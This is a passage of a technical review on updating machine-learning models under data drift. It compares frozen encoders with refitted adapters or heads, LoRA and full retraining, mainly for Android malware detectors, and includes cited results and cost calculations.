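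Errors still accumulated over longer periods. In the 2012–2018 data, the low malware threshold let in more and more harmless apps mislabelled as malware, especially after four years, and the XGBoost model's false alarms rose from 1.0% to 2.3%. A few true labels can help far more than many pseudo-labels. In a separate experiment on the 2019–2021 apps, labelling 50 randomly chosen apps a month gave an F1 of 62.5, while labelling the 50 apps the model was least certain about gave 81.3. Adding pseudo-labels for the rest raised this only to 81.7. The 81.3 is higher than the 68.3 from retraining on true labels in the main experiment, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

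All these models were fully retrained or had all their weights fine-tuned. With a frozen encoder, wrong pseudo-labels can damage only the adapter and head, which the team can restore from a stored version.

#### Aligning old and new representations

Another approach trains the adapter to make new representations look like old ones, so that a head trained on old labels still works. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested this with frozen text encoders. They trained an adapter and head to tell positive text from negative, using labelled product and restaurant reviews. They used unlabelled film reviews or financial news to align the representations.

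They tried two kinds of alignment. In adversarial alignment, a second network learns to predict which source a representation came from, and the adapter learns to make those predictions wrong. Distribution matching directly reduces a measured distance between the two sets of representations.

On film reviews, alignment did not improve macro-F1 for any encoder, and all versions of each encoder scored within 0.006 of one another. The table gives macro-F1 on financial news.

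| Frozen encoder | No alignment | Adversarial | Distribution matching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the encoder has learned little about the new kind of text and can hurt when it has already learned a lot. The evidence is thin because the financial test set has only 93 examples and most results come from a single training run. The smallest encoder started at 0.309, close to the 0.28 a model would get by labelling every text negative, so it had an unusually large error to correct. The order of training mattered more than the type of alignment. The largest encoder scored 0.944 when adapted to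 film reviews first and then to financial news, but 0.428 when trained with the same three losses on financial news alone. Tran and colleagues also used the test texts, without labels, for alignment, so the results don't show how the adapter would do on later texts.

Alignment can also make harmless apps look like malware when class frequencies change. Suppose 40% of the old apps are malicious but only 10% of the new ones are. If an adapter makes the two sets of representations match perfectly, 40% of the new apps will be represented like the old malware, and at least 30% of all new apps will be harmless but represented as malware. A team should therefore check for label shift before aligning the representations.

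### Why an adapter forgets although the encoder is frozen

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 85.3% of pushes with the ordinary box using the frozen model alone, but in only 54% with adapters trained on the weighted box. The pretrained weights had not changed, so the drop came entirely from the adapters, which apply the same correction to every input, old or new.

The same thing happens with a single linear head. Suppose z has two numbers and the head flags an app when w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b is above zero. The table shows this score for four kinds of app under three heads.

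| App | z | Trained on old window: w = (1, 0), b = −0.5 | Then trained on new window: w = (−1, 1), b = −0.5 | Trained on both: w = (1, 2), b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware | (2, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Old harmless | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| New malware | (0, 3) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| New harmless | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The new window contains harmless apps with z₁ = 1, so training on it lowers w₁, and the head then misses the old malware. The representation still separates all four kinds (last column), but the head forgot the old malware because nothing in the new data penalised lowering w₁.

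The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored representations from old windows into each update. Storing 2,000 representations from each of ten windows takes about 5 megabytes at 256 bytes per representation.

If a team can't keep any old data, it can instead limit how far the adapter's output moves. Fu, Lou and Yu (2026), in *One Adapter, Many Tasks*, froze an image network and trained one shared adapter on 20 groups of new classes in turn. After the last group, the plain adapter classified 48.75% of images correctly across all 200 classes. Their method, FACET, reached 79.97% with two main additions:

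- The adapter receives a code for the current group and uses it to rescale and mix its internal values, so that different groups can get different corrections from the same weights. This alone raised accuracy to 60.02%.
- Before each new group, the program saves a copy of the adapter. During training it passes each new image through both the copy and the current adapter, using the code of a randomly chosen earlier group, and penalises the squared distance between the two results. Adding this raised accuracy to 78.23%.

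The penalty needs no old images, but it protects the adapter's behaviour only on images like the new ones. Fu, Lou and Yu acknowledge that it may be weaker when new data are very different from old data. FACET also has to predict each test image's group, which it does by choosing the group whose classifier has the highest confidence. Accuracy would be 81.62% if this prediction were always right.

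### One adapter or several

A team can train a new adapter for each window and keep the old ones, instead of protecting a single adapter. Fu, Lou and Yu compared several such methods on the same frozen network. The table gives each method's final accuracy over all classes.

| Approach | Method | 20 groups (ImageNet-R) | 200 groups (OmniBenchmark-1K) | Trained parameters after 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
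| One adapter, overwritten | Plain adapter | 48.75% | – | – |
| One adapter, protected | FACET | 79.97% | 65.95% | 23 million |
| One adapter per group | MOS | 77.93% | 63.51% | 62 million |
| One module per group | MIN | 78.08% | 62.50% | 1,832 million |
| Merged adapters | OPCM-LoRA | 77.62% | 28.43% | – |
| Class averages, adapter trained once | APER-Adapter | 64.33% | 61.53% | – |
| Class averages and spreads | FeCAM | 71.05% | – | – |

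These tests add new classes at every step, whereas a malware detector keeps the same classes while the apps change each year. FACET's developers also ran the tests, in which FACET did best. The large gap between an overwritten adapter and the other methods probably carries over to malware detection better than the small gaps among those methods.

#### Separate adapters and routing

With separate adapters, the system must select one for each input. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen image encoder and two collections of chest X-rays, first MIMIC-CXR and then CheXpert. It trained a separate adapter and head on each collection and froze them after training. A small selector network then selects which pair to use for an image whose source is unknown.

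After training on MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC on that dataset was 0.752. After adding CheXpert, it fell to 0.740, and the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.748. The first adapter and head did not change, so they give the same prediction for the same image as before. The drop of 0.012 therefore can't come from forgetting in those parts, but it may come from routing or from how the researchers ran the evaluation. Memory for the added parts grew from 1.1 to 2.3 megabytes, so ten periods would need about 12 megabytes.

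Routing was the weak point. The selector chose the right source for 65.3% of images, averaged over the two collections, against 50% for random choice. Choosing the head with the most certain predictions worked equally well, at 65.5%. Kavitha and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.75 when the source is unknown, but that figure excludes the roughly one third of images that were routed incorrectly. They credit stored features from the first collection with keeping the selector stable, but their figures for routing without those features conflict, with 13.1% in one comparison and 67.8% in another.

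Under drift, a team may not need a router, because new inputs reflect current conditions and the latest adapter is the natural choice. Older adapters are useful mainly if old conditions return. If they return with the seasons, for example, the team can switch adapters by date.

The placement of the adapters determines how much computation they add. In *CARL-CXR* they come after the encoder, so the encoder runs once per image however many adapters there are. MOS puts adapters inside the network, and after 200 groups it took 5.7 seconds to process a batch of 32 images, compared with 0.04 seconds for FACET.

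#### Merged adapters

Merging combines the corrections into one set of weights, so the model needs no router and does not slow down as windows accumulate. In the simplest case, a layer uses W + U₁V₁ + U₂V₂, where each product is the LoRA correction from one window. Every input then receives every correction, including those meant for other data. With 20 groups this did little harm, but with 200 OPCM-LoRA's accuracy fell to 28.43%, and two other merging methods failed to train. A detector with ten yearly updates is closer to the 20-group case.

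Many of the separate corrections may be unnecessary. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026), Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues train a new LoRA adapter for each group of classes, then freeze it and train a single on-off switch for it, with a penalty for leaving it on. If the switch ends up off, they delete the adapter. On ImageNet-R, the method kept 6 or 7 of 20 adapters and matched or slightly beat the version that kept them all, with an average accuracy of 82.8% against 82.4% for one ordering of the groups. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, it kept 6 to 14 of 20, depending on the order of the groups. A team could similarly check whether any stored adapter already does well on the new window before training another.

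#### Class averages

A still simpler approach trains no adapter after the first window, or none at all. It stores the average representation of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. When n new examples with average m arrive, the stored average μ over N examples becomes

μ_new = (Nμ + nm) / (N + n)

A classifier that stores the average representation of each class doesn't depend on the order of its training data, so, like ELF's linear forecaster, it cannot forget. With 768 numbers per representation, each average takes 3 kilobytes. FeCAM also stores how each class spreads around its average, which takes up to 2.4 megabytes per class but distinguishes classes better.

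A class average that weights all past examples equally forgets nothing, but it adapts slowly to drift. If a class's average stays at 0 for ten windows and moves to 1 in the eleventh, the stored average is only 0.09, assuming each window has the same number of examples. Giving recent windows more weight fixes this but causes some forgetting. A single average also describes malware poorly because families differ widely. If the model stores one average per family, a new family adds one vector and leaves the others unchanged.

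### When a frozen encoder is too rigid

In *Adapt before Continual Learning*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that freezing the pretrained network protects old knowledge but limits new learning too much, because the network's representations may separate new classes poorly. Before learning each new group of classes, they briefly fine-tune the network, then freeze it again and train the small modules as usual.

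The fine-tuning uses class averages as anchors. Before it starts, the program computes the average representation p_c of each new class. For an image with class y and updated representation φ*(x), the loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(φ*(x), p_y)/τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(φ*(x), p_c)/τ) ]

which pulls the representation towards its own class average and away from the others. The constant τ controls how strongly. Because the averages come from the network before fine-tuning, they limit how far the representations can move.

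Lu and colleagues added this step to L2P, a method that trains small vectors fed into a frozen network. Final accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 71.9% to 75.5% with 20 classes per group and from 69.2% to 73.1% with 10. On ImageNet-A the gains were larger, from 42.6% to 48.7% and from 34.9% to 41.9%.

Lu and colleagues offer a proof that their method preserves old knowledge, but it only bounds how far the representations of the new group's images move. It doesn't cover images from earlier groups, which are the ones the model might forget, so the evidence for stability is experimental. On ImageNet-A, they measured the average forgetting of earlier groups after training on the last one. It was about 10% with a frozen network, and they report that the extra fine-tuning preserved this stability.

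The results also don't show that the network has to be unfrozen. In the comparison by Fu, Lou and Yu, L2P scored 41.7% on ImageNet-A with 20 classes per group, close to the figure in Lu and colleagues' tests, while FACET reached 64.9% with the pretrained weights frozen. FACET puts its adapter inside every block of the network, so it can change which features reach the output. A team whose refitted heads do poorly on new classes could try adapters inside the encoder before fine-tuning it. Both change z, but fine-tuning also changes the weights that every stored adapter was trained to work with.

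## Comparing adapter updates with full retraining

Updating only the adapters takes less computing time than full retraining, but a team also needs to know how much accuracy it loses. To measure the loss, the team has to run both methods on its own data, and small differences in how it treats them can change which one performs better.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both updates should use the same new labels and be tested on the same later window and memory set. Using the same labels is difficult when the model's predictions determine which samples analysts label. Many malware detectors select the apps with the least certain predictions, and these will differ between two models. Training both models on one fixed set of labels isolates the effect of the training method, while selecting samples separately for each model within the same labeling budget compares complete systems, including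 how they select samples.

A fair comparison requires tuning both methods equally well. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, found that the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for LoRA was typically about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put at least one method at a disadvantage.

Tuning also has to simulate deployment. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained detectors on one year of apps, chose the settings by simulating monthly updates over the next six months, and tested on the months after that. They found that continuous learning needs a separate tuning procedure because the settings that do best on data from the training period may not do best under drift.

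The data used to choose a model must be separate from the data used to report its score. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 re-examination of claims that small trained modules match full fine-tuning. Many of the original experiments used one dataset for both purposes and rarely tested whether differences were statistically significant. With a separate dataset and 10 to 20 training runs, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

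A useful summary is the share of the possible gain that the small update recovers:

recovered share = (small update − no update) / (full retraining − no update)

If accuracy is 60% without an update, 78% with a new adapter and 80% after full retraining, the adapter achieves 90% of the gain from full retraining. When full retraining gains only a point or so, chance can change this percentage a lot, so a team should look at the three scores as well.

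### The case for freezing

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed how full fine-tuning can damage a good encoder. A version of its two-feature example illustrates how this happens. Suppose the target is y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies z by a single weight v, whose correct value is 1. Every training input has x₂ = 0, for example (1, 0) with the answer 1.

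1. With the encoder frozen, training can change only v, which moves to 1. The model then gives the new input (0, 1) the correct answer, 1.
2. Full fine-tuning can also change b₁ and b₂. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1.
3. If v starts at 0, the predictions are too low. Training raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27.
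4. The model now answers every training input correctly, but for (0, 1) it predicts v · b₂ = 0.79. The head has adjusted to a stretched first feature, while the second feature has kept its old scale.

A worse starting head does more damage. If v starts at 3, training ends at v = 2.85 and b₁ = 0.35, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 2.85. If the team trains the head first, v is already 1 when the encoder becomes trainable, so the training error is zero and neither the head nor the encoder changes.

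Kumar and colleagues prove that when a two-layer linear network has good features and the new data differ strongly from the training data, fine-tuning from a random head has a positive error on the new data throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid this error.

They then tested real image networks on ten shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy.

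| Method | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New head on a frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Freezing the encoder lowered accuracy by about 2 points on familiar data and raised it by about 7 points on shifted data. Training the head first and then the whole model gave the highest accuracy on both, with about the same computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

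Three of the ten shifts account for almost 90% of the frozen encoder's average lead: sketches (79.7% against 55.5%), artistic renderings of ImageNet classes (70.6% against 52.4%) and deliberately hard photographs (45.7% against 27.8%). On the other seven, the lead averages 1.2 points. The measured distortion also fits the theory only loosely. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction.

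Full fine-tuning was more accurate than the frozen encoder when the shift was slight. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to closely match the CIFAR-10 images used in training, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the frozen encoder 82.7%. Full fine-tuning was also more accurate when the pretrained encoder was weaker, scoring 71% against 66% on shifted animal photographs.

These results apply only partly to a model being maintained under drift. Kumar and colleagues trained without labels from the shifted data, whereas a maintenance update trains on the new window of data and is then used on the next. If drift is gradual, the difference between those two windows is more like the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 than the shift between sketches and photographs. Their theory also assumes that pretraining covered both the original and the shifted inputs, but an encoder pretrained before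 deployment has not been trained on later data.

The mechanism still matters for inputs that the new labels don't cover, such as those from an old malware family that returns or from a sudden change soon after an update. A team that fine-tunes the whole model can reduce the risk by refitting the head before unfreezing the encoder.

Research on adding classes over time also supports freezing the encoder. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) surveys KLDA, a method that keeps a large self-supervised encoder frozen and stores statistics of each class's representations instead of training any weights. On text and image classification, KLDA matched the accuracy of fine-tuning the same encoder on all classes at once. However, adding classes is different from drift, and Momeni and Liu ask what happens when the encoder's features are not rich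 enough.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA trains small corrections to the frozen weights, so it can change the representation while still training few parameters. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared it with full fine-tuning in 72 pairs of runs on Qwen and Llama language models, matching the model, dataset and batch size in each pair. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 pairs, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. For example, if full fine-tuning lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.50, LoRA at 98% lowers it to 1.51.

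Earlier results depend heavily on how the researchers set up LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a comparison on more than 100 language tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. In another, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when it corrected only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, but matched it when it corrected every linear layer. In a third, larger corrections let LoRA match full fine-tuning when the model learned to follow instructions, but not when it continued pretraining on new text. Continued pretraining is the closest of these cases to training an encoder on new data.

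Small experiments can make the two methods look more alike than they are. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compared them on sonar images. Single training runs had suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only in networks above a certain size, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated every run three times. With the larger network, full fine-tuning of all 300 million weights scored 0.698 and LoRA 0.679, a difference of 0.018 with a margin of ±0.060. With the smaller network, the difference was −0.001 with a margin of ±0.151, so either method could have a large advantage. LoRA's scores varied about half as much between runs, which is useful to a team that trains each update only once.

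*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to Swiss German using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA lowered the word error rate by 2.28 percentage points in about 56 hours, and full fine-tuning lowered it by 2.96 points in about 73 hours, so LoRA achieved 77% of the gain. But the LoRA run made about one pass over 675 hours of speech, while the full run made two passes over 1,367 hours. The difference in error rate could therefore come from the data, the method or both. The training times are also hard to compare, because the full run processed about four times as much speech in 1.3 times as long.

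The two models can also differ even when their scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the trained weight matrices. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, LoRA stays closer to what the model learned in pretraining and forgets less, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. Either tendency can help under drift, depending on whether the old knowledge still holds.

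None of these experiments tested a model on data from a later period than its training data. They show that small corrections inside a network can come close to full fine-tuning on a fixed task, but they provide less evidence about an adapter placed after the encoder.

LoRA also saves less computation than its parameter count suggests, because training still requires forward and backward passes through the whole network. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* cites research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. An adapter trained on stored encoder outputs saves far more computation.

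### The case for updating the encoder

Unlike Sabbah and colleagues, Android malware researchers have mostly retrained the encoder at every update. Chen and colleagues found that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 99 to 76 within six months. They update their own detector's encoder and classifier together each month.

Training uses pairs of apps. For two malicious apps of the same family, the loss is the distance d between their representations. For two harmless apps, or two malicious apps of different families, the loss is the amount by which d exceeds a margin m. For a harmless and a malicious app, it is the amount by which d falls short of 2m. With m = 10, two trojans of different families at distance 12 add 2 to the loss, while a trojan and a harmless app at the same distance add 8. Training therefore groups all malware loosely and each family tightly, and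 keeps harmless apps away from malware.

Each month the program picks the apps whose predicted labels conflict most with the labels of their nearest neighbours. Analysts label 50, 100, 200 or 400 of these apps, and the program then continues training the detector from its existing weights on both old and new labels. With 200 labels a month on apps from 2013 to 2018, the detector missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method and 38% for a detector that was never updated.

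The updates can work within a month. In June 2014 the detector missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, and its F1 fell to 83. Analysts labelled some of those samples, and in July the F1 was back at 94. A new head on the old encoder might also have recovered if the encoder already separated Mecor from harmless apps, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

They also compared continuing training from existing weights with retraining from scratch. They concluded that continuing is better, because a few hundred new labels are a tiny part of the training set and have little influence when training starts over. Their tables support this only moderately. Across two neural detectors, two datasets and four label budgets, continuing gave the higher F1 in 11 of 16 comparisons, but in one of the other five it was 10 points worse.

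#### Two later detectors

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) also trains on unlabelled apps. It randomly flips about 1% of an app's features and keeps the model's prediction as a pseudo-label if the model's confidence is at least 95%. It then flips about 5% of the features and trains the model to give the same prediction. Each month it requests labels for apps that lie near the decision boundary, far from any labelled app, or both.

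With 400 labels a month, the detector reached an F1 of 77.7 on the *LAMDA* apps, compared with 30.9 without updates. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen apps gave 36.1, so choosing which apps to label can matter more than how a team uses the labels. Chen's detector scored 43.0 in the same test, but it wrongly flagged about 90% of harmless apps, and a simple linear classifier flagged 92%. Such high error rates suggest a problem in how these baselines were trained or reported, so the 35-point lead over Chen's detector is weak evidence.

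Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly against freezing the encoder. In *ALPHA*, they say that once the data drift, a learned representation becomes outdated and cannot support reliable detection in the long run. Their method retrains both the encoder and the classifier in every window. It divides the label budget between apps unlike anything in the training data and apps on which plausible versions of the classifier would disagree. It also gives more weight to old training apps that resemble the new ones.

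The table gives F1 for the three detectors, including two attempts by other researchers to reproduce Chen's results.

| Detector | Apps from 2013–18, 50 labels a month | 400 labels | Apps from 2020–21, 50 labels a month | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, as published | 89.2 | 93.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| The same method, run by Haque and colleagues | 89.2 | 92.4 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
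| The same method, run by Han and colleagues | 88.4 | 92.4 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| *CITADEL* | 90.1 | 93.5 | 72.7 | 82.7 |
| *ALPHA*, on Chen's type of encoder | 88.3 | 91.1 | 70.0 | 75.5 |

On the newer apps, both reruns of Chen's method came out about 10 points below its published score. Haque and colleagues kept the apps used for choosing settings out of later training, which may explain part of the drop. *CITADEL* looks slightly worse than Chen's method when compared with the published score, but clearly better when compared with the reruns.

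#### The missing baseline

None of the three studies includes, among its main comparisons, the same encoder frozen after the first year with a classifier refitted each month, so they show that updating the whole model beats leaving it unchanged, but not that the encoder has to change. Sabbah and colleagues did not test a fully retrained model. Kamol and colleagues compared training on each new year alone, training on each new year plus a sample of old apps, and retraining from scratch on everything so far. None of these methods freezes part of the model.

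The nearest evidence is a comparison in *ALPHA*, where Han and colleagues trained a linear classifier on either a compressed list of standard app features or the output of an encoder that they retrained in every window. The table gives F1 when the program requested labels for the apps the classifier was least certain about.

| Test | Labels per window | Standard features | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
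| Apps from 2020–21, monthly updates | 50 | 53.6 | 68.4 |
| Apps from 2020–21, monthly updates | 400 | 59.9 | 75.7 |
| Apps from 2013–18, monthly updates | 50 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Apps from 2013–18, monthly updates | 400 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| Apps from 2013–18, yearly updates | 50 | 75.6 | 70.0 |
| Apps from 2013–18, yearly updates | 400 | 80.9 | 79.0 |

The retrained encoder clearly outperformed the standard features on the newer apps, where Han and colleagues measured about 2.4 times as much drift as on the older ones. It did worse than the standard features with yearly updates. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of encoder handles gradual change well but copes less well with the larger jumps between years. Yearly updates also supply only a twelfth as many labels, which may be too few to retrain an encoder well. The comparison used a list of standard features instead of a pretrained encoder,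 so the results are not conclusive, but they suggest that frequent updates and plentiful labels favour retraining the encoder.

To settle the comparison, we would need to test four versions of one detector: a refitted head, a refitted adapter and head, full fine-tuning, and full retraining. The test would be quick with encoders this small. Han and colleagues ran 60 monthly updates of the encoder and classifier in about 31 minutes on one H100 GPU, or about half a minute per update.

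### When the savings pay for the pretraining

If an encoder is large enough for freezing to save real computing time, the team first has to pay for pretraining. Let P be the cost of pretraining, a the cost of a small update and F the cost of a full retraining. Over T windows, the frozen design is cheaper when

P + T · a < T · F, which means T > P / (F − a)

Suppose pretraining takes 2,000 GPU-hours. In each window, full retraining on labelled data takes 400 GPU-hours and an adapter update takes 2, nearly all of it for running the encoder once over the new data. The two approaches use equal compute after 2,000 / 398 = 5.03 windows, so the frozen design has used less in total from the sixth window. After ten windows it has used 2,020 GPU-hours, compared with 4,000 for full retraining.

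The result depends strongly on the kind of adapter. With LoRA inside the encoder, if each update takes 67% of the computation of a full retraining (a = 268 GPU-hours), the break-even point moves to the sixteenth window. If the team uses an existing pretrained encoder, P is zero and updating the adapters takes less computation than full retraining from the start.

The encoder will probably need replacing eventually. If the team pretrains a new one every k windows, the compute per window is P/k + a, so k also has to exceed 5.03 to use less compute than full retraining. Over 12 windows, replacing the encoder once, after the sixth, brings the total to 4,024 GPU-hours, compared with 4,800 for full retraining. Replacing it every four windows takes 6,024, which is more than full retraining. If refreshing the encoder took less compute, the team could replace it more often and still use less than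 full retraining.

#### Running a large encoder

Adapter updates reduce total computation only if the training they save also exceeds the extra computation needed for predictions. Suppose the frozen encoder is the DINOv3 model that needs about 80 billion multiplications per image, and the alternative is a smaller network that needs 4 billion per image and 20 GPU-hours for a full retraining. Freezing the large pretrained encoder then saves 18 GPU-hours per window. If a GPU performs 50 trillion multiplications a second in practice, the large encoder takes about 1.5 milliseconds longer per image, so the extra prediction time reaches 18 GPU-hours after about 43 million images. A hospital would not process that many images in a month, but a large photo service would quickly exceed that number.

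#### Labels, delays and errors

Labels often cost more than computing. According to *HYDRA* (2026), which proposes another malware detector, labeling accounts for most of the operating cost of methods that update a detector only after its performance declines. If a review team costs $800 a day and labels 80 apps a day, each label costs $10, and 400 labels take five days.

Errors cost money too, both while the old model is still in service and afterwards if the small update is less accurate. Assume the following for a 30-day window:

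- The model makes 1 million predictions, and each error costs 10 cents.
- The outdated model makes 5 more errors per 100 predictions than a fully retrained one.
- The model with a new adapter makes 1 more error per 100 than a fully retrained one.
- The new adapter enters service on day 6. The fully retrained model needs longer training and checks and enters service on day 9.
- A GPU-hour costs $2.

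| Cost per window | New adapter and head | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $4 | $800 |
| 400 labels | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Extra errors before release | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Extra errors after release | $800 | $0 |
| Total | $5,804 | $6,300 |

The adapter update now saves $496 per window instead of $796, so the $4,000 for pretraining pays off in the ninth window instead of the sixth. If the accuracy gap between the two models is more than about 1.6 points, full retraining is cheaper in every window, so the pretraining never pays off. If each error costs $1 instead of 10 cents, a gap of about 0.7 points is enough to make full retraining cheaper.

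The decision can therefore depend on a difference of about one point, which takes many labels to measure. If the two models disagree on 5% of inputs, a test set needs about 2,000 labelled examples to reduce the margin of error to one point. At $10 each, those labels would cost $20,000, more than the total saving over many windows. A team can avoid most of that expense by running the comparison once on past windows, for which it already has labels.

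## Refreshing or replacing the encoder

A team that replaces its encoder on a fixed calendar may do so too early or too late. It can instead base the decision on the refitted-head test if it also trains a reference model on each new window. The table shows hypothetical test accuracies.

| Model | Window 1 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted head on the frozen encoder | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Refitted adapter and head, m = 16 | 91.0% | 85.5% |
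| Refitted adapter and head, m = 64 | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Reference model, encoder included | 92.0% | 90.5% |

By window 5 the reference model has lost 1.5 points, so the data have become slightly harder. The best frozen version has lost 5.4 points, and a bottleneck four times as wide gains only 0.1. This indicates that the encoder is out of date. If the wider adapter had reached 90%, that would have meant the narrow one was too small. If the gap had already been 4.9 points in window 1, the likely fault would be how the team pretrained or chose the encoder, not its age.

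Before changing the encoder's weights, the team can try an adapter inside the encoder or in front of it, since either may recover information that later layers discard. Neither helps if the information is missing from the feature list, as some instruction sequences were in Fu, Pei and Tanha's Android detector. Such a detector needs a new feature list, and therefore at least a new first layer.

At the earlier figures of 10 cents an error and 1 million predictions per window, a gap of 4.9 points costs $4,900 per window. An encoder that took 2,000 GPU-hours to train at $2 each would cost $4,000, so it would pay for itself in one window if it closed that gap.

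### Continued pretraining with few trained parameters

The way to refresh an encoder with the least compute is to continue its self-supervised training on recent unlabelled inputs while changing only a small part of it. An app encoder would again learn to fill in hidden features, now in new apps. This training needs the decoder, which Sabbah and colleagues' procedure discards after pretraining, so a team that expects to refresh its encoder will need to keep the decoder.

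In *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, Dani and Liebe (2026) refreshed two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They continued each encoder's original training on unlabelled recordings, updating only the final layer, then froze the whole encoder and trained a linear head. The table compares this method with training a linear head on the untouched encoder.

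| Encoder | Share of parameters trained | Abnormal recordings, AUROC | Seizures, AUROC | Seizures, AUCPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 28.8% | 75.1 → 78.3 | 46.9 → 83.1 | 1.5 → 31.5 |
| CBraMod | 9.0% | 62.7 → 77.4 | 54.1 → 83.7 | 17.4 → 24.6 |

AUCPR summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds. Random guessing would score about 1.5 on the seizure data, because seizures make up about 1.5% of the data. With BIOT frozen, the linear head did no better than guessing.

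Dani and Liebe report AUCPR gains of up to 20 times and updates to only 9% of parameters, but no single model achieved both. BIOT's AUCPR rose twentyfold with 28.8% of its parameters trained, while CBraMod's rose by a factor of 1.4 with 9.0% trained. The seizure test also covers only two patients. The encoders' unfamiliarity with the data does not explain all of the improvement either. CBraMod's pretraining recordings came from the same hospital system as the abnormality data, yet its AUROC on that data rose by 14.7 points, compared with 3.3 for BIOT, whose pretraining data came from elsewhere.

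A refresh may not need all the new data. Dani and Liebe fixed the total number of training examples processed and varied how many were distinct. A total of 1.2 million, for instance, allows 12 passes over 100,000 recordings or 3 passes over 400,000. Scores peaked with 20 to 50% of the available recordings, and using more recordings with fewer passes over each did not raise them further. The number of patients who supplied the recordings made no significant difference, although on the abnormality data they varied it only from 900 to 1,800.

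#### Medical images

*Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for Medical Image Analysis* (Sorkhei, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing which parameters to train when continuing the self-supervised training of DINOv2 encoders on eye photographs, mammograms and images of colorectal tissue. The table gives average scores for the largest encoder. The nearest-neighbour column measures the representation directly, because the classifier labels each image using the training images with the most similar representations.

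| What the refresh trained | Nearest neighbours, encoder frozen | After fine-tuning all weights on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no refresh) | 86.3 | 94.9 |
| All weights | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| LoRA corrections | 89.5 | 95.1 |
| Only the constant terms (BitFit) | 90.1 | 95.5 |
| Some weights after each attention step (APLA) | 91.9 | 95.8 |

The best refresh added 5.6 points when the encoder stayed frozen afterwards and 0.9 points when labelled training then updated every weight. Refreshing therefore helps a frozen design much more than one that fine-tunes the whole model. The unlabelled and labelled training used the same images, so these results don't show how much a large extra collection of unlabelled images would add.

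APLA, the best method, overwrites a random subset of the existing weights and adds no module. A LoRA refresh, by contrast, can be removed to recover the old encoder exactly. VPT, which trains a few extra input vectors, lowered the smallest encoder's nearest-neighbour score from 83.4 without a refresh to 82.4.

APLA reduced GPU memory by up to 40.1% and increased training speed by 25.2%. Training only the last layer can save more memory and time, because the backward pass stops there.

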